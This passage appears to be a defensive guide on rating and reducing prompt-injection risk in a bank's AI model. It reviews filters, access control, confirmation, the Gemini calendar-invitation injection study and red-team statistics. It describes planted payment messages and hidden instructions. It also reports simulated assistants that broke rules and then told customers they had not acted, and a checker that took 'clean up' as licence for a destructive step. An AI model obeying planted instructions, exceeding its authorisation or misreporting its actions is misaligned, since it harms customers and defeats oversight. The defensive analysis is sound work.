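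Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four sets of controls against a baseline of no controls. The "guardrails" in the table clean incoming text, separate instructions from data and restrict attempts to override the operator's instructions.

| Controls | Easiest way in | Injection step | Lower of the two | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 (high) | None |
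| Device control only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 (medium) | 3 |
| Controls on all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 (medium) | 2–3 |
| Guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 (medium) | 1–3 |
| All five ways in, plus human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 (medium) | 2–4 |

Protecting users' devices does little on its own, because an attacker can still steal a login. Once controls cover all five ways in, adding human approval does not change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this a practical advantage, because organisations can see when they are about to pay twice for the same reduction. They still recommend human approval as a last resort for high-impact clinical actions.

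Attacks on the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks are also rated 7.5 before controls, but execution controls alone lower the rating to 5.3. These controls include a list of permitted tasks and checks that tasks run in the right order.

### Problems with the scores

Nagaraja and Bahsi produced these numbers without testing attacks on the assistant. They decided, for example, that cleaning up the text raises attack complexity from low to high. The formula then lowers the score by the same amount whether the clean-up stops 5% of attacks or 95%.

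Measured effects can be much smaller than assigned ones. Karagjaur tried 100 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks on Mistral Small 3.1, a model that anyone can download. Without the official safety measure, 78% of the applicable prompts produced harmful output. With it, 70% did, a relative reduction of about 10%. In the tree, changing complexity from low to high cuts the injection step's score by 43%, from 3.89 to 2.22. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because exploitability is not a success rate and Karagjaur tested one model for harmful text, not for its response to injected instructions, but they do show that an assigned change guarantees little about a control's measured effect.

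The majority rule causes a different problem. Nagaraja and Bahsi give an example with two ways in for an attacker, both of low complexity. Adding a control to one raises its complexity and creates a tie. Ties count as high complexity, so the injection step's score falls from 2.84 to 1.62. Yet an attacker who takes the unprotected way in faces the same injection step as before. They describe this way of resolving ties as conservative, although it lowers the score and makes the system look safer.

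Taking the lowest score for an AND also ignores the benefit of a second layer of defence. Suppose one attack in ten gets past the login controls and one in ten gets past human approval. If the two fail independently, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. A second control may therefore reduce the real risk tenfold without changing the tree's score. The reduction will be smaller if the same attacks defeat both controls, so the bank has to find out whether they do.

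Controls that limit damage don't affect the score either, because the impact is fixed. A £100 cap on payments to new payees would lower the severity of the planted payment message from medium to low in the bank's table, but it wouldn't change the score in the attack-defence tree.

The same is true of monitoring. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave alerts, logs and audits out of the score because these don't make it harder for an individual attack to succeed, though they say such controls still reduce risk by shortening the time to detection. A bank that chose controls only by their effect on this score would never buy monitoring. OWASP's method does count detection, so active detection would cut the payment message's likelihood score from 7.125 to 6.125.

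The scores also help little in deciding which path to treat first, because 13 of the 15 paths in the study score 7.5 before any controls. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this partly to their choice of serious, network-accessible attacks. They advise using the scores to compare controls rather than treating equal scores as equal risks.

### When any customer may be the attacker

The score of 5.3 for protecting all five entry points depends on making attacks harder for a malicious user. In a hospital, limiting roles could keep patients away from functions meant for clinicians. But a bank's assistant has to serve anyone with an account, and the former husband needs only his ordinary login, so no login control keeps him out.

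Nagaraja and Bahsi did not score this case, but it can be recalculated with their formula. The malicious user stays at 2.84, with low complexity, while the other four ways in get their controls. The easiest way in then scores 2.84 instead of 1.62. Three of the five ways in still have high complexity, so the injection step scores 2.22 under the majority rule. The final score uses the lower of these two values, which gives 3.60 + 2.22 = 5.82, rounded up to 5.9.

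This result still assumes that short sessions and device controls, which raise the complexity of two other ways in, also make the injection harder for a customer who logs in normally. If the injection stays easy for that customer, it scores 3.89, so the limit is the 2.84 for getting in and the final score is 6.5.

| Controls | Score in the study | Recalculated, majority rule | Recalculated, customer's route stays easy |
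|---|---|---|---|
| Every way in that the bank can protect | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Guardrails only | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Guardrails and human approval | Not scored | 5.3 | 5.3 |

In the study, protecting entry points scores better than guardrails alone, but for an assistant open to every customer, it scores the same or worse. Guardrails with human approval reach 5.3 without any protection of entry points, though the study did not score this combination for prompt injection. Approval only helps if the approver isn't the attacker. A customer's confirmation may stop a payment that a stranger planted, but the former husband would confirm his own request for someone else's balance. These scores rest on the same assigned changes as the originals, so they give reason to question the study's ranking but don't measure what works.

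### Compare the price of a control with the loss it prevents

Nagaraja and Bahsi set out to find which controls reduce exploitability most per unit of cost, but their cost levels only rank the controls, so a reduction can't be divided by a cost of "2–3". The cost range also doesn't show how many controls are involved. Protecting all five entry points takes six controls and the guardrails take three, yet their cost ranges look almost the same.

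The bank can compare costs in pounds for the payment message because it has already estimated an average loss of £32,640 a year, from about 27 thefts of £1,200 each. The effects and costs below are invented.

| Control | Effect | Loss prevented a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter on payment messages | Stops 60% of thefts | £19,584 | £10,000 |
| £100 cap on a new payee's first day | Each theft costs £400 instead of £1,200 | £21,760 | £4,000 |
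| Confirmation screen for new payees | Customers refuse 90% of planted payments | £29,376 | £12,000 |

The figure for the cap depends on someone noticing each theft before the first day ends. Customers' time should also count against a control. If customers pay 200,000 new payees a year and each confirmation takes ten seconds, they spend about 556 hours a year confirming payees.

The cap saves the most after costs, £17,760 against £17,376 for the confirmation screen. But with the cap, about 27 customers a year would still have money stolen, even if each lost only £100 and got it back. With the confirmation screen, about three would. A bank whose risk appetite limits the number of customers robbed should therefore choose the screen.

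A control is also worth less once another is in place. With the confirmation screen in place, the remaining loss is £3,264 a year. A filter that stopped 60% of it would save £1,958 and cost £10,000. The real saving would probably be smaller, because an alert customer would also refuse the crude messages that a filter can catch.

The bank should consider more testing before it buys anything. Most of the £32,640 average loss comes from the 10% chance that the model follows one planted message in ten. If further tests ruled this out and didn't change the relative odds of the other two possibilities, the average loss would fall to £9,600. The confirmation screen would then prevent £8,640 of losses but cost £12,000, while the cap would prevent £6,400 and still cover its cost.

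## How filters, access limits and output checks work, and how well

The savings calculated for the planted payment message depend on two invented figures: a filter stops 60% of thefts, and customers refuse 90% of planted payments. Published measurements of real controls vary widely. In general, the most dependable controls are those that ordinary software enforces without relying on a model's output.

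### Content filters

The bank can put content filters on what customers type, the documents and payment messages the assistant reads, and the model's draft replies.

The simplest filter is a list of rules, such as a pattern that matches any 16-digit card number. Rules need few resources, and staff can see exactly why a rule blocked a message. They work well for text with a fixed format, but customers can word a request in countless ways, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider filtering by words alone fragile. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a pattern-based filter on deliberately difficult examples. The filter caught 69% of the violations, and 73% of its blocks were correct. The paper cautions that such figures show how a filter fails but don't predict its error rates on ordinary traffic.

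A classifier learns from labelled examples to give each message a score, and the bank blocks any message that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared prompt-injection filters on 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, three of the five larger classifiers caught 96–99% of the attacks, and the other two caught about 80%. These thresholds are rough, because 1% of 150 queries is only one or two messages.

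A model-based judge is a language model that receives a policy and a message, often with the earlier conversation, and gives a verdict. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a retail bank that trained its own language model to sort customers' messages into categories such as privacy breaches and harmful language. Its developers argue that a model produces fewer false alarms than keyword rules because it can use the context. Judges are slower than keyword rules and cost more to run.

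Some systems start with a check that takes little compute and run a more compute-intensive one only when needed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built filters mainly to withhold information about weapons and describes them in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Separate filters on input and output | A cheap check on every exchange, and a stronger one on those it flags |
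| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless queries refused because of the filter | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Result against attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

The check that needs little computing power uses values from inside the model as it processes the text. A bank that rents its model usually can't access those values, so it depends on the provider for this kind of filter. Anthropic's filters cover a narrow subject, so the bank shouldn't expect a general filter to do as well on payments.

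### How much filters differ

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 filters on prompts and model outputs. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested filters on documents that an assistant retrieves. The table shows the best-balanced filters from the first comparison and three filters from the second.

| Text checked | Filter | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
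|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard-8B | 90.4% | 9.1% |
| Answers | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 89.4% | 14.8% |
| Retrieved documents | ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Retrieved documents | Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Retrieved documents | Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% |

Prompt-Guard catches slightly more planted instructions than ProtectAI's classifier but flags most harmless documents. Help pages contain many instructions, such as "open the app and freeze your card", and a filter that doesn't have the customer's question can't easily distinguish these from an attacker's instructions. Llama Guard flags harmless documents slightly more often than those with planted instructions, probably because its developers trained it to find harmful content in general. It is therefore the wrong filter for a bank that wants to stop the planted payment message, even if it does well at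 its intended job.

The error rates in the first two rows depend partly on what counts as harmful. Wu and colleagues had three language models label each text and used the majority label, so some of the counted errors may be reasonable disagreements.

False alarms also depend on how customers write. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one filter, Granite, flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts containing one word typical of attacks and 10.6% of those containing three. A customer who types "ignore my last message, I meant the savings account" might trigger a filter like this.

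On more ordinary harmless prompts, the four filters in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) had false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 2.2%. A filter can have a low rate just because it blocks very little. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) and *Conf-Guard* (2026) both report that attackers who keep trying still get past filters.

Filters suit scenarios where the text itself is the problem, such as abuse, dangerous advice or an obvious planted instruction. They do little against the former husband, because "What is the balance of this account?" is a normal question from the account's owner, and the wording doesn't show whether the person asking has a right to the answer.

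### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 messages a month, 100 of them malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

1. It catches 100 × 0.95 = 95 malicious messages.
2. The other 999,900 messages are harmless, and it flags 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 of them.
3. It therefore raises 95 + 9,999 = 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are real.

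Only about one in 106 alerts flags a malicious message. The filter works well, but harmless messages outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one. If staff spent two minutes on each alert, they would need 336 hours a month, roughly the working time of two people.

A better detection rate would barely help, since catching all 100 malicious messages would add only five real alerts. Reducing false alarms matters much more:

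| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | All alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 100,085 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,095 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 595 | 16% |

A second, more careful check can have the same effect. If it dismisses 95% of the 9,999 false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, staff receive about 585 alerts, of which about 85 are real. But the bank then misses about 15 malicious messages a month instead of five.

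The bank can also run the filter only where attacks are most common. Suppose 80 of the 100 malicious messages are among 20,000 payment messages from first-time senders. Filtering only those 20,000 would raise about 275 alerts, 76 of them correct, but would miss the 20 malicious messages elsewhere.

If the filter blocks messages instead of flagging them, its mistakes disrupt customers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a customer who sends 20 harmless messages a month has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99²⁰), if each message carries the same independent risk. A milder response is to switch off the payment tool for the rest of the conversation while the assistant keeps answering questions. The customer can still pay through the app's ordinary screens.

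Operators learn of false alarms through complaints and abandoned conversations, but they may not learn of a missed attack until someone loses money. Filters' explanations are also of limited use to staff who review alerts. Wu and colleagues measured how much these explanations overlapped with the passages that made a text harmful, and even the best filter scored below 15%. The measure penalises long explanations and paraphrases, so some explanations may be better than the score suggests.

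A filter may also fail to reach a verdict. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, one model-based judge reached its output limit before giving a verdict on 63 of the 300 queries, 59 of which were attacks. The software treated a missing verdict as "harmless", so the judge's overall detection rate fell to 55%. The bank should decide in advance whether a message without a verdict goes to staff or gets a safe refusal.

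### Access control

Access control works the same way however a customer words a request. When a customer logs in, the bank's login system creates a session record containing the customer's number, which the model cannot change. A checkpoint between the model and the tools then handles each request:

1. It takes the customer number from the session record and ignores any identity given in the conversation.
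2. It checks whether the assistant has permission to use the requested tool.
3. It checks the details, such as the amount and the payee, against fixed limits.
4. It runs the tool on that customer's records only.
5. It logs the request and the decision.

The former husband can't get his former wife's balance from the model, even by convincing it that it is in test mode, because the balance never enters the prompt. An assessor can therefore work out the worst case from the permissions alone, by assuming that an attacker writes every request the model makes.

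Writing the same rule in the operator's instructions does not have this effect. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written as instructions to a coding assistant. By its strict standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a matching built-in control, and the rest depended on the model following them.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested a simulated bank that left enforcement to the model. The model had a manual of rules, but the bank's tools carried out every request, even a forbidden one. Four models, all small enough for a bank to run on its own computers, each handled 156 cases under five arrangements of the surrounding software. They followed the identity-check rules in every case. When spouses or other third parties were involved, the models handled between 85% and 100% of cases correctly, depending on the arrangement. A failure could be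 a leak or a refusal to someone entitled to access.

### Narrow permissions and limits

In one set of tests, *LEANGUARD* (2026) let an agent read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything. For simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms, the developers turned written policies into 45 rules covering 43 tools. Software drafted the rules and people corrected them. Two of the rules were stricter than the original policy. Such rules can refuse requests the organisation meant to allow, which is the main drawback of access control. At a bank, this is most likely to harm carers, joint account holders and others with an unusual but legitimate right of access.

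*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested three leading models on simulated airline and retail tasks, with and without rules enforced outside the model. When the rules blocked something, the agents followed policy better without becoming less successful at their tasks. With 32 agents running at once, checking the rules added a median delay of less than a millisecond.

Transaction limits reduce the damage from a request that passes the other checks. A limit should apply to totals as well as single payments. If the bank allows £100 to each new payee on the first day but doesn't limit the number of new payees, an attacker can still take £1,000 that day by paying ten of them. A daily limit of £100 across all new payees would prevent this, but it would also inconvenience someone who has just moved house and needs to pay a removal firm and a locksmith.

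Access control cannot stop harm done through permitted access. A thief who logs in as a customer has that customer's rights. An assistant can quote the wrong card fee without accessing anything forbidden, and a customer persuaded by a fraudster on the phone may sincerely want to make the payment. Access rules also protect only the data retrieved through them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that access rules on retrieved documents don't protect secrets in the operator's instructions. Such rules also don't protect the assistant's memory if one customer's notes end up in another's prompt.

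*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool requests, notes that a refused request never runs, so it appears only in the log of blocks. A sudden rise in blocks may mean an attack or a badly written rule. A rule that is too loose produces no blocks, so to find one, testers have to log in as one customer and try to reach another's records.

### Confirmation by customers and staff

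For an action that is hard to undo, the checkpoint can pause the request until a person approves it. The approval screen should take the payee and amount from the request itself, because a customer who relied on the model's description could approve a payment different from the one in the request. In 26% of the rule violations in Huyut's simulated bank, the assistant took an action and then told the customer it had not.

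Asking users to approve an assistant's actions works only if they read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding assistant's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

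Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. A bank customer asked "Pay £900 to a new payee?" has an easier decision and more to lose, so would probably do better. But the results are a reason to doubt the invented figure of 90%.

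If customers refused planted payments at the testers' rate, the confirmation screen would prevent only £4,439 of the £32,640 average yearly loss from these payments, and it would cost £12,000. It would pay for itself only if customers refused at least 37% of them. The bank can measure the refusal rate by showing test customers a payment they didn't ask for.

People seem to pay more attention when the question is less routine. Users of Anthropic's coding assistant reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The bank should therefore ask for confirmation of new payees and large amounts but not of every bill. If staff approve requests, the bank can insert known bad ones to measure how many they catch. An approval rate close to 100% with very short reading times suggests approval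 has become a habit.

### Checking answers against records and documents

Output checks are most reliable when software can compare an exact value with a record. For example, software can check every amount in a draft reply against the results of the account lookup. If the lookup returned £142 and the draft contains £412, the software blocks the reply.

In a stricter design, the model writes a placeholder and ordinary software fills in the balance. The model then can't get the digits wrong, but it may still put the savings balance in a sentence about the current account. Either design adds little delay, and an unexpected rise in mismatches is an early sign of a fault.

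Answers about policies are harder to verify because their meaning matters as well as their figures. One method splits the draft into claims, finds the relevant passage in a trusted document for each, and uses a model to judge whether the passage supports the claim. This could have caught the Air Canada chatbot's answer, which contradicted the policy page it linked to. But the check only tests whether the answer agrees with the document, so if the bank's help page gives last year's card fee, an answer that repeats it will pass.

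Failed searches are another weak point. In one of Huyut's setups, the models could read the manual only by searching it. They broke a rule in 17.1% of the cases where the search found no relevant section, compared with 10.3% of the other cases. A checker that uses the same search may miss the same sections, so it should reject any claim for which it finds no source.

Compliance staff can approve fixed wording for statements that are too important to paraphrase, such as the terms on which a customer can cancel a loan. The model chooses which statement applies, and software inserts it unchanged. This prevents wording errors, but the model can still choose the wrong statement, such as the one for a personal loan when the customer has a mortgage. The fixed text may also sound stiff, and someone has to update it when the rules change.

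### Checking actions against written rules

A second model, or a second run of the same model, can review an action before the software carries it out. In one of Huyut's arrangements, the reviewer was the same model as the assistant. It received the bank's manual and the conversation, and had to approve every message and every action that would change something.

| | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
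|---|---|---|
| Cases with a rule violation | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| Cases where the assistant wrongly failed to act | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Unauthorised-payment cases handled correctly | 69% | 88% |
| Loan-withdrawal cases handled correctly | 67% | 67% |
| Text the models had to process | 1× | About 1.8× |

The reviewer removed a third of the violations without making the assistant noticeably more likely to refuse legitimate requests. It didn't help with loan withdrawals, where customers had 14 days to cancel and the models often miscounted them. Huyut suggests that the reviewer made the same date errors as the assistant.

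Ordinary code can check whether a customer still has time to cancel a loan. In the simulated bank, the date was 26 October and customers had 14 days to cancel, so they could still cancel a loan signed on 12 October but not one signed on 11 October. A program that subtracts the dates will get this right every time if the recorded signing date is correct. Across all the arrangements, 154 of the 287 cases with a violation involved withdrawals outside the permitted rules, including withdrawals from mortgages and from loans past the deadline. Simple checks on the date and type of loan could therefore have prevented this kind of violation in more than half of those 287 cases.

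Huyut tested moderately sized models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger models may count days better. The bank and its customers were also invented.

Anthropic's automated check on its coding assistant shows the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the assistant's own explanations, which could lead it to approve something dangerous. A fast first stage allows or blocks each action, and a slower second stage reconsiders the blocked ones.

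| | Harmless actions blocked | Real risky actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions by its staff but had only 52 real examples of actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission for a destructive step.

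Results also depend heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a study in which the check missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous cases. Many of those actions were file edits, which the system allowed without sending them to the checker. A bank should list which actions bypass a check before it relies on the check's miss rate.

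A false alarm does less harm if the assistant can recover from it. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the assistant receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user for input. At a bank, an assistant whose payment request fails a check might explain how to make the payment in the app.

Other studies found similar limits in checks on written rules. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), giving an agent the policy greatly reduced forbidden actions, but separate models checking the agent's actions still missed some of those that remained. Some of the tested configurations also rejected between 6% and 9% of legitimate requests. *FinGuard* (2026) tested a filter for breaches of financial rules using F1 scores, which combine the share of breaches caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The filter scored 96 on data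 security and IT violations, but 82 on corruption, which depends more on intent and context. Automated checking is therefore better suited to clear procedural rules than to rules about motives.

Staff who look for failures should compare the conversation with the record of actions, because the violations in Huyut's study that came with a false denial would look like correct refusals to anyone who read only the conversation. The 26% figure is approximate, because two language models identified the denials and the customers' scripted replies may have prompted them.

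### The OWASP Agent Control Standard

These checks need a place in the software where they can stop an action. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) defines such places for AI agents so that an organisation can use the same rules on different platforms. Its originators donated it to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which announced the addition in September.

The launch announcement for the Agent Control Standard describes three layers. "Instrument" defines hooks, which are points where the agent's software pauses to request a decision from a separate policy program. "Trace" defines common formats for recording what the agent did. "Inspect" produces an up-to-date inventory of the agent's components.

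Hooks can run when an agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory, starts another agent or moves from planning to action. At each hook, the policy program returns "allow", "deny" or "modify". To guard against the planted payment message, the bank could add a rule to the hook before the payment tool that returns "deny" if the payee is new and the customer hasn't confirmed. A rule on another hook could remove the fraudster's message before the agent stores it in memory.

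The Agent Control Standard makes a control easier to install but does not supply the bank's rules. A payment rule that checks the session record would still work when the model is misled, while a rule that relies on another language model's output would have that model's error rate. An early roadmap for the standard planned full support for "deny" and "modify" in version 3, and the first public preview was version 0.1, so a bank should test whether its platform stops a denied action. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so a supplier that promises "ACS support" should say which one it means.

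### Comparison of the controls

| Control | Likelihood or severity | How certain the effect is | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Likelihood | Low to moderate; results vary widely between filters and tests | Blocked harmless messages |
| Identity from the login session, with data limited to that customer | Likelihood of a leak, and severity because fewer records are exposed | High, if every route to the data goes through the check | Trouble for carers and others with unusual access rights |
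| Narrow tool permissions | Likelihood if the bank removes a tool; severity if it restricts one | High | Fewer tasks the assistant can do |
| Transaction limits | Severity | High, if the limits apply to totals | Delays to large legitimate payments |
| Confirmation by the customer or staff | Likelihood | Low to moderate; depends on whether people read the request | Time and interruptions |
| Code that checks figures, dates and limits | Likelihood | High for the values it covers | Very little, unless a record is wrong |
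| Model that checks answers or actions | Likelihood | Moderate; it may share the assistant's mistakes | Slower replies and some wrongful refusals |
| Approved wording | Likelihood | High for the wording, lower for the choice of statement | Less natural answers |

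## How to test the remaining risk and monitor it after launch

Once the bank has chosen its controls, it rates every scenario again. If customers refuse 90% of planted payments, the confirmation screen cuts thefts from about 27 a year to three. Three a year is a medium likelihood, and the severity is still medium, so the residual rating is medium.

No customer has used the screen yet, so this rating is a prediction. If customers refused only 13.6% of the planted payments, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, there would be about 24 thefts a year and the rating would be high. The bank can test part of the prediction before launch and the rest only in real use.

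Recording the parts of a rating separately makes it easier to update when a control fails. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), a formal model for controlling AI agents, distinguishes the likelihood of a threat, its impact, the controls in force and the exposure that remains. If the confirmation screen breaks down, a bank with these records can see which ratings depended on it, while a bank that recorded only "medium" would have to redo the assessment.

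### The Gemini assessment

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 threats to users of Google's Gemini assistants, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. They carried out the attacks on their own accounts, then rated the risk of each with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars.

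The method scores severity for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm, from negligible to critical, and uses the worst of the four. Theft of a user's emails is critical for privacy and negligible for the other three, so its overall severity is critical.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. The last column shows the scores after the proposed controls.

| Factor | Scores 3 | Scores 0 | With the proposed controls |
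|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that only threat actors own | 1: a cluster of specialised processors |
| Expertise | A layperson can do it | It takes a group of data scientists | 1: PhD-level skills in AI |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3: any time |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | How the assistant works inside | 0: details of its defences |
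| Preparation time | Under a day | Up to a year | 0: several months |
| User interaction | None | Extensive | 2: a common request, such as asking about emails |

Before any controls, 13 of the 14 threats averaged 2.4 or more, the threshold for "very likely". A proficient attacker with ordinary equipment needed only the victim's email address. A grid then combined severity and likelihood into a risk rating.

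Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats were rated high, very high or critical, but their list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. They may have counted one threat twice because it takes up two columns in their summary table, which would give 11 out of 15, or 73%. They also rated the severity of disinformation as negligible, although their definitions give it as an example of minor harm. Correcting this would raise its risk from low to medium but would not change the number of threats rated high or above.

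### How firm the residual ratings are

Nassi and colleagues then assumed that Google would add five controls:

- isolating the parts of the assistant from each other's context
- checking inputs and outputs with fixed rules
- comparing what the assistant does with and without the outside material
- asking the user before acting on outside material
- stopping one request from setting off a chain of actions.

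The reassessment changed the likelihood scores but not the severity scores. The new likelihood scores add up to 7, which divided by 6 gives 1.17. That is within the "unlikely" range, from 0.6 to just under 1.2, so every threat fell to medium or below.

One more point on any factor would raise the average to 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33, which is "moderately likely". This could happen, for example, if an attacker needed three weeks to prepare instead of several months. The last column shows the rating that the study's own grid would then give.

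| Severity | Threats | Before controls | With controls (1.17) | One point more (1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 | Critical (4), very high (1) | Medium | High |
| Severe | 1 | Very high | Medium | High |
| Moderate | 4 | High | Low | Medium |
| Minor | 3 | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Negligible | 1 | Low | Very low | Very low |

All six medium risks would become high. An organization with a medium risk appetite could launch under the published scores, but not after a change that two competent raters could easily disagree about.

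The researchers assigned the new scores by judging how hard an attack would become, not by building the controls and attacking them. They also gave every class of threat the same six scores, although the class that covers deleting calendar events gets only one of the five controls and the class that covers controlling home appliances gets all five.

The preparation score has another problem. Months of work and expensive equipment may stop the first attacker, but once somebody publishes the method, anyone can copy it. Someone copying it with a laptop, moderate skills, the victim's email address and an afternoon would score 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 15, an average of 2.5, which is again "very likely".

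The ratings may also be too high because they don't account for two measures that Nassi and colleagues recommended, telling users what the assistant has done and letting them reverse it. Their definitions classify operational harm as minor if the user can easily undo it. An undo button wouldn't help with stolen emails, though, and privacy harm accounts for most of the highest ratings.

### What Google did

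Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a response printed with the study, Google called the scenarios theoretical but said it had sped up work on its defences. It extended user confirmation to more sensitive operations, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed classifiers to filter out malicious instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes two more defences: reminders in the prompt for Gemini to stick to the user's task, and notices to users when Gemini has stopped an attack.

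Google reran the original attacks with many variations and said this confirmed that the defences were robust. Its response contains no success rates, so outsiders can't use it to estimate the likelihood of a successful attack. Its defences also only partly match the five controls in the study, so the residual ratings of very low to medium don't describe the system that Google's customers went on to use.

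In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed that a calendar invitation could still expose private meeting data (OECD, *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data*, 2026). Miggo's head of research said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the earlier study, according to Android Authority. Google fixed this flaw too. In June, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another route, through phone notifications.

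These findings show how quickly a list of attack routes goes out of date. They don't prove the 2025 ratings wrong, because a medium rating allows for some successful attacks. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and left. Google now keeps a catalogue of known attacks, assigns each an owner and generates variants for testing.

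### What a clean test run proves

Suppose testers try 300 planted messages on the bank's assistant and the model never requests a payment. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1%. The result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but a rate just below 1% is still possible.

Dividing 3 by the number of tests, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 clean tests and excluding 0.1% takes about 2,995. The bank expects the model to read 2,000 planted messages a year, so it can convert these limits into thefts per year. The last column assumes that no other control stops the payment.

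| Tests with no failures | Highest rate not ruled out | Thefts a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

On the bank's scale, more than 12 thefts a year is high likelihood and less than one is low. Ruling out a high rating therefore takes about 500 clean tests, so 300 aren't enough. Supporting a low rating takes more than 6,000.

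These figures assume that the tests are independent. If testers write 30 messages and run each ten times, the results for one message will tend to agree. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per message and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 tests are equivalent to about 158 independent ones and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur calls this correction an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the grouping when it matters. She also warns against counting each step of an adaptive attack as a test. A specialist who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run one test.

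The bank also needs evidence that its tests could have found a failure. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a run on a system known to have the weakness. Google does something similar by simulating attacks with and without each defence. If the bank's test messages fail even with every defence off, the messages were poor, and a clean run is not evidence that the defences work.

A fixed list of attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. SecurityWeek reports that attackers succeeded more often in 16 of 24 cases when they adapted to Gemini 2.0's defences.

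### Harms too rare to test for

The assistant could also accidentally leak a stranger's balance. The bank has 50,000 conversations a day, or about 18 million a year, so it would need about 55 million tests without a leak to show by testing alone that such leaks happen less than once a year. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated very low failure rates on maths questions, and for models that never failed on a question type, it could only show that the failure rate was at most 5.3 per million. At that rate, the bank could still have up to about 97 leaks a year.

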